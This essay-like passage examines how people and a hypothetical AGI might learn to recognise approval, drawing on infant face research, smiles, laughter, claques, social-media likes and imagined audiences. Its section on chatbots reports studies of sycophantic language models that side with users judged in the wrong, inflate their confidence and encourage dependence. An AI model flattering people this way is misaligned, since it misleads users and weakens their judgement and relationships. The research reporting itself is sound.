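People can control their words more easily than their faces, so Nadia might learn more from Owen's expression than from his praise. Expressions also matter because a brain can't begin to recognise approval without some built-in cue. The most likely cues are simple sights and sounds, such as a face, a direct look, a smile or a laugh. If one of these reliably accompanied approval, a fixed rule could use it to keep the estimate Â close to true approval, A.

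### Learning from a crude detector

A perceptual anchor is a crude built-in detector whose output provides the training labels for a more detailed learned predictor. Byrnes explains the fear of spiders and a gosling's attachment to its mother this way.

*Using Motion and Internal Supervision in Object Recognition* (2018) proposes an anchor that could teach a computer program to work out where someone is looking. Infants start to do this at about three to six months, but it is hard. Gaze is not a physical thing that appears in an image, and its signs in the head and eyes are subtle (*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, 2025).

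The program starts with a detector for "movers", which are roughly things that move up to an object and set it in motion. In a baby's surroundings these are mostly hands, so the detector supplies examples of hands. People also tend to look at an object as they reach for it. When a hand touches a cup, the program can therefore use the position of the head at that moment as an example of looking toward the cup. After enough examples, it can estimate the direction of gaze from the head alone.

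Learning in stages like this can be efficient. The 2025 paper compared pairs of similar networks in which only one first learned a simple concept and then used it in a harder task. That network was more accurate and needed less data.

An anchor's labels don't have to be perfect. Suppose a built-in detector labels each of Nadia's encounters as friendly or unfriendly, and is wrong at random 20% of the time. A predictor trained on these labels that also has access to voices, words and memories will learn to output about 0.8 for friendly encounters and 0.2 for unfriendly ones. If the brain treats anything above 0.5 as friendly, it will be right nearly every time.

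Systematic errors are worse than random ones. If the detector labels every polite smile as friendly, the predictor will learn that the voices and situations that go with polite smiles are friendly too, and further training will only make it more confident.

Other signals can sometimes correct an anchor. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes sketches how this might work when a small child is afraid of strangers. A detector for adult humans triggers fear by default. But if the stranger stays, plays and does no harm, the child's predictors learn to predict fun, and the fear circuit follows their prediction when the same person returns. This correction is possible because the child can tell that nothing bad has happened, whereas Nadia has no comparable way to check whether a smile was sincere.

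### What newborns recognise

The best evidence for a built-in social detector comes from newborns. Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975), in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, tested 40 babies with a median age of nine minutes. The babies turned their heads and eyes further to follow a drawing of a face than to follow scrambled versions or a blank shape.

Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, describe a replication with 24 babies in their first hour. An experimenter moved head-shaped boards slowly to the side without knowing which design was facing the baby. On average, the babies' eyes followed a face through 48°, a scrambled face through 40° and a blank board through 21°.

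Morton and Johnson attribute newborns' tendency to follow faces to an inborn mechanism they call CONSPEC, which might need no more than three dark blobs in the positions of the eyes and mouth. In an experiment with 41 newborns, the babies followed a drawn face only slightly further than three dark squares in those positions, and the difference could have been due to chance. Babies turned far more towards a checkerboard designed to suit newborn eyesight than towards the face. Morton and Johnson don't claim that newborns have any idea what a face means.

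The preference for following faces fades in the second month, as *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline* also reports. By about two months, babies instead look longer at a still face placed in front of them, which newborns don't do. Morton and Johnson therefore propose a separate learning system, CONLERN, which gradually takes over.

They consider several ways in which CONSPEC could help CONLERN. It might send a "learn now" signal whenever something face-like appears, or it might only turn the baby's eyes towards faces, so that a general learning system sees a lot of them. They favour the second explanation because it is the simplest.

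If CONSPEC only directs the baby's eyes, the grounding problem remains. The cortex will get plenty of examples and build a good model of faces, but nothing will mark that model as being about people, so a fixed reward rule will still have no way to find it. A "learn now" signal could provide the missing label. The babies' behaviour fits both explanations, so these experiments support the inborn detector in Byrnes's theory but not the role he gives it.

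Morton and Johnson cite an experiment by Kleiner as evidence that newborns detect faces. Some researchers doubt this, because a face might just suit newborns' eyesight by having large, high-contrast features. Kleiner made a picture with the same mix of coarse and fine contrast as a drawn face but a different arrangement. Newborns shown both together looked at the face 69% of the time.

Another suggestion is that babies like any pattern with more elements in its upper half. *Face Processing in Early Development* cites a study in which newborns preferred such patterns whether or not they resembled faces. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, reply that recordings of newborns' brain activity show no general preference of this kind. They also report that in chicks that had never seen a face, some neurons responded strongly to a face-like pattern, but much less when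 it was upside down or lopsided. This shows that a brain can have a detector for face-like patterns without experience of faces, though a chick's brain is very different from a baby's.

Monkeys raised without seeing faces didn't develop the usual face-selective areas of the cortex and showed no interest in faces. Kobylkov and Vallortigara suggest that an inborn detector could still exist below the cortex, and that long deprivation might disrupt later development. If so, an anchor like this would be useful only if the right examples came early enough.

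The most recent evidence suggests that newborns have a modest preference for faces. Khan, Tsompanidis and colleagues (2026), in *Sex differences in face looking preferences at birth*, showed 130 newborns, on average 33 hours old, videos of a smiling woman and a swinging pendulum toy side by side. The babies looked at the face for 54.75% of the time they spent looking at either video, a small effect (d = 0.26). Girls averaged 58.5% and boys 51.2%. The face and the pendulum differed in many ways, including colour and type of movement, so the result doesn't show that the babies were responding to the arrangement of eyes and mouth.

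### A direct look

Newborns also seem to notice when someone is looking at them. *Eye contact detection in humans from birth* (Farroni et al., 2002) found that babies two to five days old preferred a face with a direct gaze to one looking away.

The babies might have been responding to symmetry, because when someone looks to the side, more white shows on one side of each iris than on the other. In *Premises of social cognition* (2020), Guellaï, Hausberger and colleagues therefore filmed women talking while looking either into the camera or slightly above it, which left equal white on both sides. Each of 32 newborns watched one 75-second video. They looked for an average of 58.6 seconds when the woman looked into the camera and 33.1 seconds when she looked above it.

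The researchers then showed each baby photographs of the same woman and a stranger. Twelve of the 16 babies who had received a direct gaze looked longer at the woman they knew, compared with six of the other 16. This is evidence that left-right symmetry isn't the whole explanation, but the groups were small and only two women appeared in the videos. Earlier experiments had found that newborns later preferred a woman who had looked directly at them only if she had also spoken to them.

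But a direct look shows an animal that it has someone's attention, which may be friendly or hostile. According to *Origins of Knowledge*, newly hatched chicks approach face-like patterns, yet eye-like patterns can also make chickens go rigid, as they do when a predator threatens them. Byrnes makes a similar point in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* with the example of a hiding mouse, which needs to run if a fox turns towards it.

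In Byrnes's theory, gaze only has to add arousal, because a separate signal represents how the other person seems to feel. If that signal is wrong, the added arousal from eye contact can increase the reward Nadia gets from her mistake.

Some evidence suggests that newborns combine gaze with expression. *Face Processing in Early Development* reports that newborns prefer a happy face only when its gaze is direct. A smile aimed at the baby is much closer to approval than three dark blobs are. But the preference doesn't show that babies take the smile as a sign of being liked, because they may just find it interesting to look at.

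### What a smile conveys

In *Social and Emotional Messages of Smiling* (1979), Kraut and Johnston watched people at a bowling alley. Bowlers seldom smiled while facing the pins after a good shot but often smiled when they turned to their friends. Since the pleasure of a good shot should begin when the pins fall, smiling seems to depend at least as much on having someone to smile at as on feeling pleased.

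People also use smiles for different purposes. Martin, Rychlowska and colleagues (2017), in *Smiles as Multipurpose Social Signals*, distinguish three:

| Smile | What it conveys | What it implies about approval |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Pleasure, or encouragement to carry on | Often approval, if the other person caused the pleasure |
| Affiliation | Friendly intentions and no threat | Goodwill, but perhaps no pleasure in what the other person did |
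| Dominance | Superiority or scorn | Often disapproval |

A detector that responded to any upturned mouth would give all three kinds of smile the same label. But people react to the differences. In an experiment by Martin, Abercrombie and colleagues (2018), male students gave short speeches and saw smiles that supposedly came from someone judging them. Dominance smiles produced a stronger hormonal stress response than the other kinds. Nadia's learned predictor could therefore become much better than a crude smile detector if she had another way to find out what each smile meant.

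Many psychologists have treated the Duchenne smile, in which the muscle around the eye contracts and raises the cheek, as a mark of sincerity. But *Can Duchenne Smiles Be Feigned?* (Krumhuber and Manstead, 2009) found that many people could produce one on request. Owen may therefore be able to give Nadia a Duchenne smile just to spare her feelings.

The problem extends beyond smiles. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence that facial movements reveal emotions, asking how reliably an expression accompanies an emotion and how specific it is to that emotion. Owen's smile is an unreliable sign of pleasure if he often keeps a straight face when he is pleased, and an unspecific one if he also smiles when he is embarrassed.

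Barrett and colleagues conclude that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that these links are too weak, and vary too much between situations and cultures, for anyone to infer an emotion confidently from a face alone. They also criticise a common type of experiment in which people match photographs of posed faces to a short list of emotion words. The list makes agreement easier, and the posed faces may differ from the ones people make when they feel the emotion.

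Faces are still useful to Nadia. She knows Owen and what she just said to him, and she can watch what he does next. She had to learn what she knows about the situation, and that knowledge makes his smile informative.

### Laughing together

Laughter might be harder to fake. In *Detecting affiliation in colaughter across 24 societies*, Bryant, Fessler and colleagues (2016) recorded pairs of American students laughing together. Some pairs were friends and others had just met. The researchers played very short clips to 966 listeners around the world, who had to say which pairs were friends.

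Listeners were right 61% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They did better than chance even in societies very unlike the students' own. Friends' laughter tended to be faster and more irregular in pitch and loudness, which may be what the listeners noticed. In *The Perception of Spontaneous and Volitional Laughter Across 21 Societies* (2018), Bryant and colleagues asked listeners whether a laugh came from a real conversation or had been produced on request. Average accuracy ranged from 56% to 69% across societies.

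These results suggest that some of the information in laughter doesn't depend on a shared culture. They don't show that the ability to detect it is inborn, since people everywhere grow up hearing both kinds of laughter. The listeners' accuracy was also low. If their mistakes were equally common in both directions, one clip that sounded like friends should raise the estimated probability of friendship only from 50% to 61%. Nadia would learn more from a whole evening of laughter than from a short clip. A genuine laugh would still show only that Owen was amused, and he might be laughing at her.

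### Pictures that nobody is looking out of

A crude face detector also produces false alarms. Adults see faces in clouds and on the Moon, and Kobylkov and Vallortigara note that rhesus monkeys, too, are drawn to face-like objects.

A picture of eyes might make people feel watched, and so behave as though their reputation were at stake. Bateson, Nettle and Roberts tested this in *Cues of Being Watched Enhance Cooperation in a Real-World Setting* (2006). They put a picture beside an honesty box in a university coffee room and switched it each week between eyes and flowers. People paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in the weeks with eyes.

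A later paper, *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (Northover, Pedersen and colleagues, 2017), combined the available experiments in two meta-analyses and found that images of eyes did not make people more generous on average or more likely to give anything at all. Such images may still affect other behaviour. Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019) concluded from a separate meta-analysis that they reduce antisocial acts such as littering and theft.

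The lack of an effect on generosity doesn't refute an inborn eye detector. A poster might trigger the detector briefly without affecting what people give, because they know that nobody is there. If so, it would be reassuring that an approval-seeking agent's world model could also cancel an obvious false alarm, but it could do this only if it knew the alarm was false. Nadia knows that a poster can't see her, but Owen's polite smile is harder to dismiss because he is a real person looking at her.

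### Approval without sight

People born blind never see a smile or meet anyone's eye, but they still care what others think of them. In *Insights from the Blind* (1977), the psychoanalyst Selma Fraiberg described a small group of blind babies who smiled at their mothers' voices, though touch and play made them smile more reliably. So visual cues can't be the only way people start learning about others' feelings. This fits Byrnes's theory, in which people also have built-in detectors for voices and touch.

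Blind people also make the expressions that others rely on. Matsumoto and Willingham (2009) compared photographs of blind and sighted judo athletes at the 2004 Paralympic and Olympic Games and found that they moved their faces in much the same ways after winning or losing. Athletes who had just lost a final, including blind ones, often gave a polite smile at the medal ceremony, so people evidently don't need to see polite smiles to learn to produce them.

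An AGI with several kinds of detector would similarly be able to manage without one of them. Extra cues are less helpful when they share a cause. Suppose Owen's face, voice and words each seem warm with probability 0.9 if he approves of Nadia's buns and 0.6 if he doesn't, and that she starts at 0.5. If the three cues were independent once his opinion was given, all three together would justify an estimate of

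0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.6³) = 0.77

But if Owen has decided to be nice, his face, voice and words will all be warm. In the extreme case where they always match, three warm cues give no more evidence than one, so the correct estimate is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60.

Programmers could give an AGI built-in detectors for faces, voices and direct gaze. These would help it find people, notice when someone was attending to it and start learning what people do when they are pleased, but they wouldn't measure approval. The gaze-reading program can rely on people usually looking at what they pick up, whereas no equally simple and dependable event accompanies approval. An AGI that used smiles and laughter as labels for approval would learn to predict when people smile and laugh, including when they are only being polite.

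## Likes, hired applause and automated flattery

Owen's polite smile at least comes from someone who has tasted the buns. Counterfeit approval is a signal that looks like approval but doesn't come from anyone approving of anything. For example, a theatre can hire people to clap, a sound engineer can add laughter to a comedy, and a computer can display "well done" after every answer.

Suppose Nadia posts a photograph of her buns on an app for home bakers, and a comment appears at once: "You have a real gift!" The app sends this to everybody. She could respond in three ways:

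| Nadia's response | What she believes | Her reward |
|---|---|---|
| She is fooled | A fellow baker admires her buns | Full |
| She knows, but responds anyway | Nobody has looked at her buns | Full, or nearly |
| She knows, and discounts the comment | Nobody has looked at her buns | Little or none |

Telling Nadia how the app works can solve the problem if she is fooled. If she already knows and is still pleased, more knowledge won't help, because her estimate Â is right but her reward doesn't follow it. An agent like this could reward itself by writing praise to itself.

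### Hired applause

In 1820 an entrepreneur called Sauton opened an agency in Paris that supplied theatres with a claque, a group of hired applauders. According to Flame Tree Pro's *The Claque*, some members specialised in shouting approval, and others carried hidden smelling salts to make themselves cry. Ordinary applause cost five francs, groans 12.5 and renewed applause 15. Crosten (1946) describes how Louis Véron, director of the Paris Opera from 1831 to 1835, planned the applause for a new work as carefully as anything on stage. He left the details to the claque's leader, Auguste Levasseur.

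Most claqueurs looked like everyone else, so they often fooled the audience. Some claques even hid a man in a dark corner to hiss after a fine passage, so that the indignant audience would applaud wildly. A fake signal could therefore produce genuine approval.

The singers, however, knew that they had paid for the applause. Interlude's *The Fight for Spontaneous Applause* cites an 1886 newspaper report that members of the court opera and ballet in Vienna regularly paid the chief of the claque a percentage of their salaries. They may have enjoyed the applause anyway, but the payments don't show this, because they also had practical reasons to pay. Applause could win over the rest of the audience, and some claques booed performers who refused to pay.

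Baranowski, Teichmann and Hecht (2017), in *Canned Emotions*, tested the effect of something like a claque on an audience. They showed people film clips while assistants in the same room laughed or screamed on cue. The laughter made the clips seem more amusing, and the screams more frightening. Both effects were stronger than in a similar experiment with recorded sounds.

### Recorded laughter

Charlie Douglass, a technical director in early television, invented a machine called the "Laff Box" that added laughter to programmes. He reportedly took some of the laughs from a Marcel Marceau concert (Lieberman et al., 2009). Marceau was a mime, which presumably made it easier to record the laughter cleanly. His audience was truly amused, but by his performance rather than the jokes that viewers later heard.

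Laughter of this kind signals approval of a joke, not of the listener, so experiments on it are only indirect evidence about approval reward. They are useful because researchers can play everyone the same laughter and change what people believe about it.

In the experiment with recorded sounds, Baranowski and colleagues tested 30 students one at a time. They told the students in advance that some clips would have added sound, so the students had good reason to know that nobody was laughing at the film with them. The recordings still affected how amused the students said they were, though not how much they liked the clips. Each student saw clips with laughter, with screams and with neither, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected.

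Chapman (1973) found a similar split. People who heard jokes with recorded laughter laughed more and for longer, but they didn't rate the jokes as significantly funnier. A fake signal can apparently change a person's immediate reaction while having little effect on her considered opinion. However, *Laughter regulation in solitary and social contexts varies across emotion regulation strategies* reports a more recent experiment in which people did rate jokes as funnier when laughter followed them. Suppressing their own response made no clear difference to this effect.

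People also respond to deliberate laughter. In a 2019 experiment described by the science news service Scimex, posed laughs made jokes seem funnier, though spontaneous laughs had a larger effect. The difference can be tiny. *Mapping the differential impact of spontaneous and conversational laughter* reports an average funniness rating of 3.34 for words paired with spontaneous laughter and 3.27 for words paired with conversational laughter, which is more controlled.

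In other experiments, people discounted laughter because of what they believed about it. Lawson and colleagues (1998) told some listeners that the laughter they heard was live and others that it was pre-recorded. Laughter that listeners believed was recorded had less influence on how they judged the material. In *It's not funny if they're laughing* (Platow, Haslam and colleagues, 2005), participants laughed longer, smiled more and rated the material more favourably when they believed the laughter came from members of their own group, such as students at their university, than when they believed it came from outsiders or heard none.

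Platow's result is important because participants' beliefs about who was laughing affected their own smiling and laughing as well as their ratings, so they were judging whose laughter counted and not just reacting to the sound. The experiment didn't test what happens when people know that nobody was laughing at the joke.

Laugh tracks may also have less effect in ordinary viewing than in the laboratory. When Lieberman and colleagues tested four whole episodes of *The Andy Griffith Show*, the laughter had no effect on three and a negative effect on the fourth, which viewers found especially funny and enjoyable. Nosanchuk and Lightstone (1974) had found that laughter improved people's opinion of weak anecdotes but not of good ones. People seem to rely on others' laughter mainly when they aren't already amused.

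### Praise that doesn't depend on the work

Fogg and Nass (1997) tested this more directly in *Silicon sycophants*. They had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task, and the computer gave each person sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. The people in the flattery group had been told beforehand that the compliments had nothing to do with how well they did.

They still felt better, enjoyed the interaction more and thought more highly of the computer than people who received generic feedback did. Their responses were similar to those of people who believed their praise was sincere. This is the best evidence here that fake approval can please someone who knows it is fake.

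The flattered people also thought they had performed better, although the praise gave them no reason to. The flattery apparently affected their beliefs too, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate an accurate belief from a mistaken reward. Perhaps people understood the instructions at the start but stopped applying them once the compliments began.

The experiment also had only about 14 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between sincere praise and flattery. It shows that knowledge didn't remove the effect, but it can't rule out that knowledge reduced it.

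### Counting likes

A "like" on social media conveys even less than a line of praise. People have no innate detector for a heart symbol and a number, so they must learn that these mean approval. If likes produce reward, this supports the part of Byrnes's theory in which learned predictors extend an innate reaction to new signals.

Sherman and colleagues (2016) scanned the brains of 32 teenagers while they looked at photographs, including some of their own, in an imitation of Instagram. The likes supposedly came from other participants, but the researchers controlled whether each photograph had many or few. *A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies* reports that the nucleus accumbens, a reward-related area, was more active when the teenagers saw their own photographs with many likes. The researchers later found the same pattern in 26 university students.

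The participants were fooled into thinking the likes came from real people. *Wanting to like* (Hughes, Leong and colleagues, 2018) also used invented approval but varied its apparent source. The researchers told 22 young men that women had rated their photographs for attractiveness, but a computer had generated the ratings at random. Reward-related brain areas responded more to favourable ratings only when the ratings seemed to come from women the men had rated highly. These responses also predicted that the men would later find those women more attractive.

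All the ratings were equally false, so the men's reason for discounting some of them was unrelated to whether they were genuine. Similarly, Nadia may ignore a stranger's sincere compliment and treasure a false one that appears to come from Owen. Caring about the source protects her from false compliments only if she can tell who the source is.

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, asked whether likes also affect what people do. They analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people, using a model in which the user learns how long to wait before posting again. Posting in quick succession takes more effort, but waiting means going without likes. A simple version of this trade-off is:

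cost of a gap = C / τ + R × τ

Here τ is the number of days between posts, C is the effort of posting, and R is the average number of likes a day the user has learned to expect. The best interval is τ = √(C / R). If C is 16 and Nadia expects 4 likes a day, she should post every two days. If her average rises to 16 likes a day, she should post every day.

People's behaviour fitted the model in its general pattern and numerically. They spaced their posts in a way that tended to maximise their average rate of likes, allowing for effort and what they lost by waiting. Records of ordinary posting can't easily show that the likes caused this, since someone with more to share might both post more and attract more likes. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an online experiment with 176 people that imitated a social media site, and found that likes influenced posting as the model predicted.

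In the simple version, R has no term for who sent the likes. If a thousand automated accounts began to like Nadia's photographs, the formula predicts that she would post more often, even if she knew the accounts were automated. The formula's good fit doesn't show that real people would do this, because most users in the data presumably thought that people had sent their likes. An experimenter could test this by telling half the users that most of their likes came from automated accounts, then checking whether they posted less than the others.

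### Chatbots that agree

Chatbots can produce approval that responds to the details of what someone has said. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives an example of this sycophancy, in which a chatbot is likely to say yes whether someone asks if films are getting longer or asks if they are getting shorter.

If a chatbot praises bad plans almost as often as good ones, Nadia learns little from its praise for her plan to open a bakery. The same is true of a polite colleague, but she can test the chatbot more easily, by describing the opposite plan and seeing whether it praises that too.

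Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common such praise was. They gave 11 language models, including GPT-4o, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

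In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues then compared the effects of replies that endorsed a person's conduct with those of replies that criticised it. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a single reply. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives in a live chat. The differences between the endorsing and critical replies, on scales from 1 to 7, were:

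| Experiment | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varied writing style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varied stated author | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition, because readers often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people less sure of themselves rather than flattery making them surer.

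In the live chat, people also trusted the endorsing model more, rating it higher for competence and integrity, and said they were more likely to return to it with similar questions. If Nadia asks whether Owen was right to be annoyed about the buns, she will tend to go back to the chatbot that said he wasn't. The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so she would have less reason to reconsider what he thinks of her. But the experiments didn't measure participants' beliefs about the other person's opinion.

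An experiment by Cheng and colleagues comes closest to testing whether it helps to know that a reply came from an AI. They told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although AI systems had written all the replies. People trusted the reply less and rated its quality lower when they thought it came from an AI. But the label didn't significantly change the reply's effect on their sense of being right or their willingness to make amends.

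People can know that a machine wrote a reply without knowing that it would have sided with almost anyone. Participants often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so many of them didn't realize this. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people respond to flattery they know is counterfeit. Participants who thought the adviser was more objective were also more strongly affected. This suggests that people might discount the praise if they understood how little it depended on what they had done, though the experimenters didn't tell them this.

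Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had people hold short conversations with chatbots about divisive subjects such as gun control. Agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. Here too, people missed the bias in flattery, judging the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Talking to agreeable chatbots also led people to rate themselves higher, compared with the average person, on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

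Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts made people's views more extreme and certain, while validation made the conversations enjoyable. Someone could therefore learn to check a chatbot's facts and still enjoy its praise. The paper was a preprint and had not yet been peer-reviewed when PsyPost reported on it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

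Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* points out that Cheng and colleagues studied only brief interactions. People who used the same chatbot for a year might notice that it praised everything, or they might come to depend on it and see less of the friends who would disagree with its praise.

### A predictor that lags behind

Clapping, laughing and writing a compliment all take some time and effort, so when people had to do these things themselves, they were reasonable evidence that someone was pleased, even allowing for politeness. Hiring a claque was expensive enough to be fairly rare. Recordings, automated accounts and chatbots can now produce the same signs in bulk for almost nothing, which makes the signs much weaker evidence. A brain that learned what they meant under earlier conditions will keep responding to them until something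 corrects it.

Cheng and colleagues argue that because people rate flattering answers highly, developers who train on those ratings have probably made their models more flattering. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that some versions of GPT-4o had been "overly flattering or agreeable".

Suppose Nadia used to receive ten compliments a week, of which eight were sincere, and a predictor in her brain has learned to treat a compliment as a sign of approval with strength 0.8. The baking app then adds 90 automatic compliments a week. Only 8 in 100 are now sincere, so the correct strength is 0.08. She finds out whether a compliment was sincere in one case out of 20, chosen at random, and each time the predictor moves 5% of the way towards the truth. On average, its output after n discoveries is

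0.08 + 0.72 × 0.95ⁿ

After the first week, with five discoveries, the output is still 0.64. It falls below 0.5 only after 11 discoveries, which take more than two weeks. If she never finds out which compliments are automatic, it stays at 0.8.

Nadia's world model can change much faster, because she can read one sentence about how the app works. For a while, she would know the praise was empty, but the predictor that supplied her reward would still treat it as real. This would explain what Fogg and Nass found, though nobody has measured such a predictor. In Byrnes's theory the delay could be permanent, as with cross-talk, because nothing she discovers about the app would correct the predictor that reads other people's feelings.

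The laughter experiments suggest that a belief can also weaken the response immediately. In Byrnes's circuit, this could happen through arousal, which should be lower when nothing is at stake. Suppose a sincere compliment from a friend gives Nadia a reward of 0.28, as Owen's smile at her joke did. If she knows that a comment is automatic and her arousal is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the reward falls to 0.056, a fifth as much.

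Even this large discount may not be enough when flattery is so plentiful. In a week, eight sincere compliments would bring her a reward of 8 × 0.28 = 2.24, while 90 automatic ones would bring 90 × 0.056 = 5.04. More than two-thirds of her reward would come from comments she knew to be empty. To get most of her reward from real people, she would have to discount each automatic compliment by more than 91%. Her arousal might fall that far if the app kept repeating itself, but a chatbot that praised something new every day could slow that decline.

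An agent can therefore learn an accurate Â through predictive learning and still be rewarded by counterfeit approval. It would have a reason to seek out flattery or produce its own, and it could enjoy the result without deceiving itself. Judging plans in advance might prevent some of this, since imagining Owen's contempt could deter Nadia from buying a thousand likes. But she doesn't plan the app's compliments, so she may never consider what he would think of her enjoying them.

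## Approval from people who are absent, dead or fictional

Nadia can get approval from outside, as when an app flatters her, but she can also imagine it. The person she imagines can be absent, dead or fictional. Her grandmother, who taught her to bake, died ten years ago. When Nadia throws out a burnt batch instead of covering it with icing, she imagines her grandmother nodding and feels pleased.

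Her grandmother's imagined nod might keep Nadia's standards up when nobody is watching. But the nod comes from Nadia's own imagination, and she wants to see it more often, so she might gradually start to imagine a less demanding grandmother.

### Pride

Byrnes thinks pride is often the feeling of giving oneself this reward. Because short-term predictors let a thought alone produce reward, Nadia can get it by thinking briefly about how she would look to someone she admires, even if nobody has found out what she did.

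Byrnes gives the example of a person whose friends and idols like baggy jeans. This person feels a little pride when he wears a pair, and a little more when he mocks a stranger's skinny jeans, because his friends would enjoy that too. Later he will probably tell them the story and get their real approval as well. Byrnes also noticed that when someone important to him compliments an essay he has published, he gets a strong urge to reread it. He now thinks he imagines the other person reading each paragraph and liking it, but so faintly that he had never noticed.

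Imagined approval can add up even if each instance gives very little reward. Owen's smile at Nadia's joke gave her a reward of 0.28. Suppose an imagined smile gives her 1% of that, or 0.0028. If she imagined approval 10,000 times a day, which is Byrnes's guess for some people, she would get 28 a day, as much as from 100 real smiles. If she imagined it 100 times a day, she would get as much as from one real smile. Nobody has measured how often people imagine approval or how rewarding it is, so it is unclear how much of anyone's reward comes from it.

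Imagined disapproval works the same way. Byrnes compares it to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. Knowing the spider can't get out doesn't immediately stop the anxiety. Nadia may be certain that nobody will check her expense claim and still feel bad about padding it, because the plan reminds her of times she was caught. Byrnes is confident that this happens, at least in the short term, though the effect may be very small.

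### The department chair and the Pope

Psychologists have tried to show experimentally that people have an imagined audience. In *Selected Abstracts*, Baldwin summarises his work on what he calls relational schemas, learned patterns of how interactions with a particular person usually go.

In a 1987 experiment by Baldwin and Holmes, 40 women students pictured the faces of either two campus acquaintances or two older family members. When they later rated how much they enjoyed a sexually permissive story, they tended to give answers that would suit the people they had pictured. In a second experiment, 60 men experienced a failure. Those whom the researchers had made self-aware judged themselves harshly if they had recently pictured people whose acceptance depended on success, but not if they had pictured people who accepted them more or less regardless.

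Three years later, Baldwin, Carrell and Lopez had psychology graduate students rate their own research ideas after slides flashed up too briefly for them to notice. Some slides showed their department chair scowling, and others showed a different person looking approving. The students rated their ideas lower after the scowl. Both the person and the expression differed between the slides, so the chair's authority may have played no part in the lower ratings.

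The second study deals with that problem. Catholics rated themselves after being shown a subliminal picture of either the Pope or a stranger, both looking disapproving. The Pope's picture lowered their ratings and the stranger's didn't, but the Pope's picture had no effect on Catholics who practised their religion relatively little. This fits Byrnes's theory well, since disapproval should hurt only when it comes from someone who matters to the person.

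But there are good reasons to doubt the result. Replication Index's *Unconscious emotions mindless citations of questionable evidence* (2021), a post on a blog about the reliability of psychological research, suggests that it is extremely difficult to show people facial expressions, especially smiles, without their noticing. Its author tried to do this on computers, but people still detected the smiling faces. He also had trouble publishing studies in which he found no subliminal effects on feelings. If the graduate students noticed the chair's face, they may have guessed what the experimenters expected.

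Independent researchers have also had little success with social priming, the wider field that studies how subtle cues affect what people think and do. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 attempts to repeat such experiments as closely as possible:

| Who repeated the experiment | Attempts | Significant effect in the original direction | Average effect (d) |
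|---|---|---|---|
| A team with at least one original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 |
| An independent team | 52 | 0 | 0.002 |

Some defenders of priming say that the effects depend on delicate conditions that outsiders fail to reproduce. Baldwin's own later work found conditions of this kind in 1994, when the name of a critical or accepting person affected people's mood and view of themselves if the name was subliminal, or if something had made them more self-aware. Such conditions may be real, but Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) describes how they can also disguise failed replications. After a famous report that words about old age made people walk more slowly, several studies didn't reproduce the effect, but journals published them as discoveries about when it occurs.

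These doubts apply less to the 1987 experiments, which had participants deliberately picture their audience and are also closer to what Byrnes describes. But the experiments were small, and participants' ratings of a story or of themselves don't show whether an imagined audience would stop anyone from cheating.

Susan Andersen and her colleagues studied how feelings about an important person carry over to strangers. Participants described someone important to them and later learned about a new person who shared a few of that person's traits. They tended to misremember the new person as having other traits of the original, and to like the new person more if they liked the original. They also expected more acceptance if the original had accepted them. If Owen's new assistant has the accent and dry humour of Nadia's grandmother, Nadia may start with a high Â for the assistant that is based on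 her grandmother. If the assistant in fact dislikes her, the assistant's reactions can correct that estimate.

### A God who sees everything

An all-seeing God should be an ideal audience for testing whether imagined judgement makes people behave better, because believers can't expect to escape notice. Shariff and Norenzayan reported that people who had just worked with religious words gave more money to an anonymous stranger in the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide a sum and the other has no say.

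Later results conflict. In 2015, Gomes and McCullough published a preregistered replication of the experiment that found no effect. In *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* (2018), Billingsley, Gomes and McCullough note that meta-analyses and preregistered replications had disagreed. They moved the game online, where participants could be practically certain of their anonymity. This matters because someone who gives generously in a laboratory may be thinking of the experimenter rather than God.

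In *Effects of Religious Priming Concepts on Prosocial Behavior Towards Ingroup and Outgroup*, Batara, Franco and colleagues (2016) reported that religious ideas, particularly those about spirituality, did make people in the Philippines more helpful. That result would need independent confirmation before it could outweigh the failures.

Even if the effect is reliable, it might not come from a sense of being watched. *The Influence of Divine Rewards and Punishments on Religious Prosociality* describes an experiment in which the words "heaven" and "salvation" made people more generous than neutral religious words such as "temple" did. Secular words such as "applause" and "admire" also had this effect. People may have been anticipating approval, or the pleasant words may have put them in a better mood.

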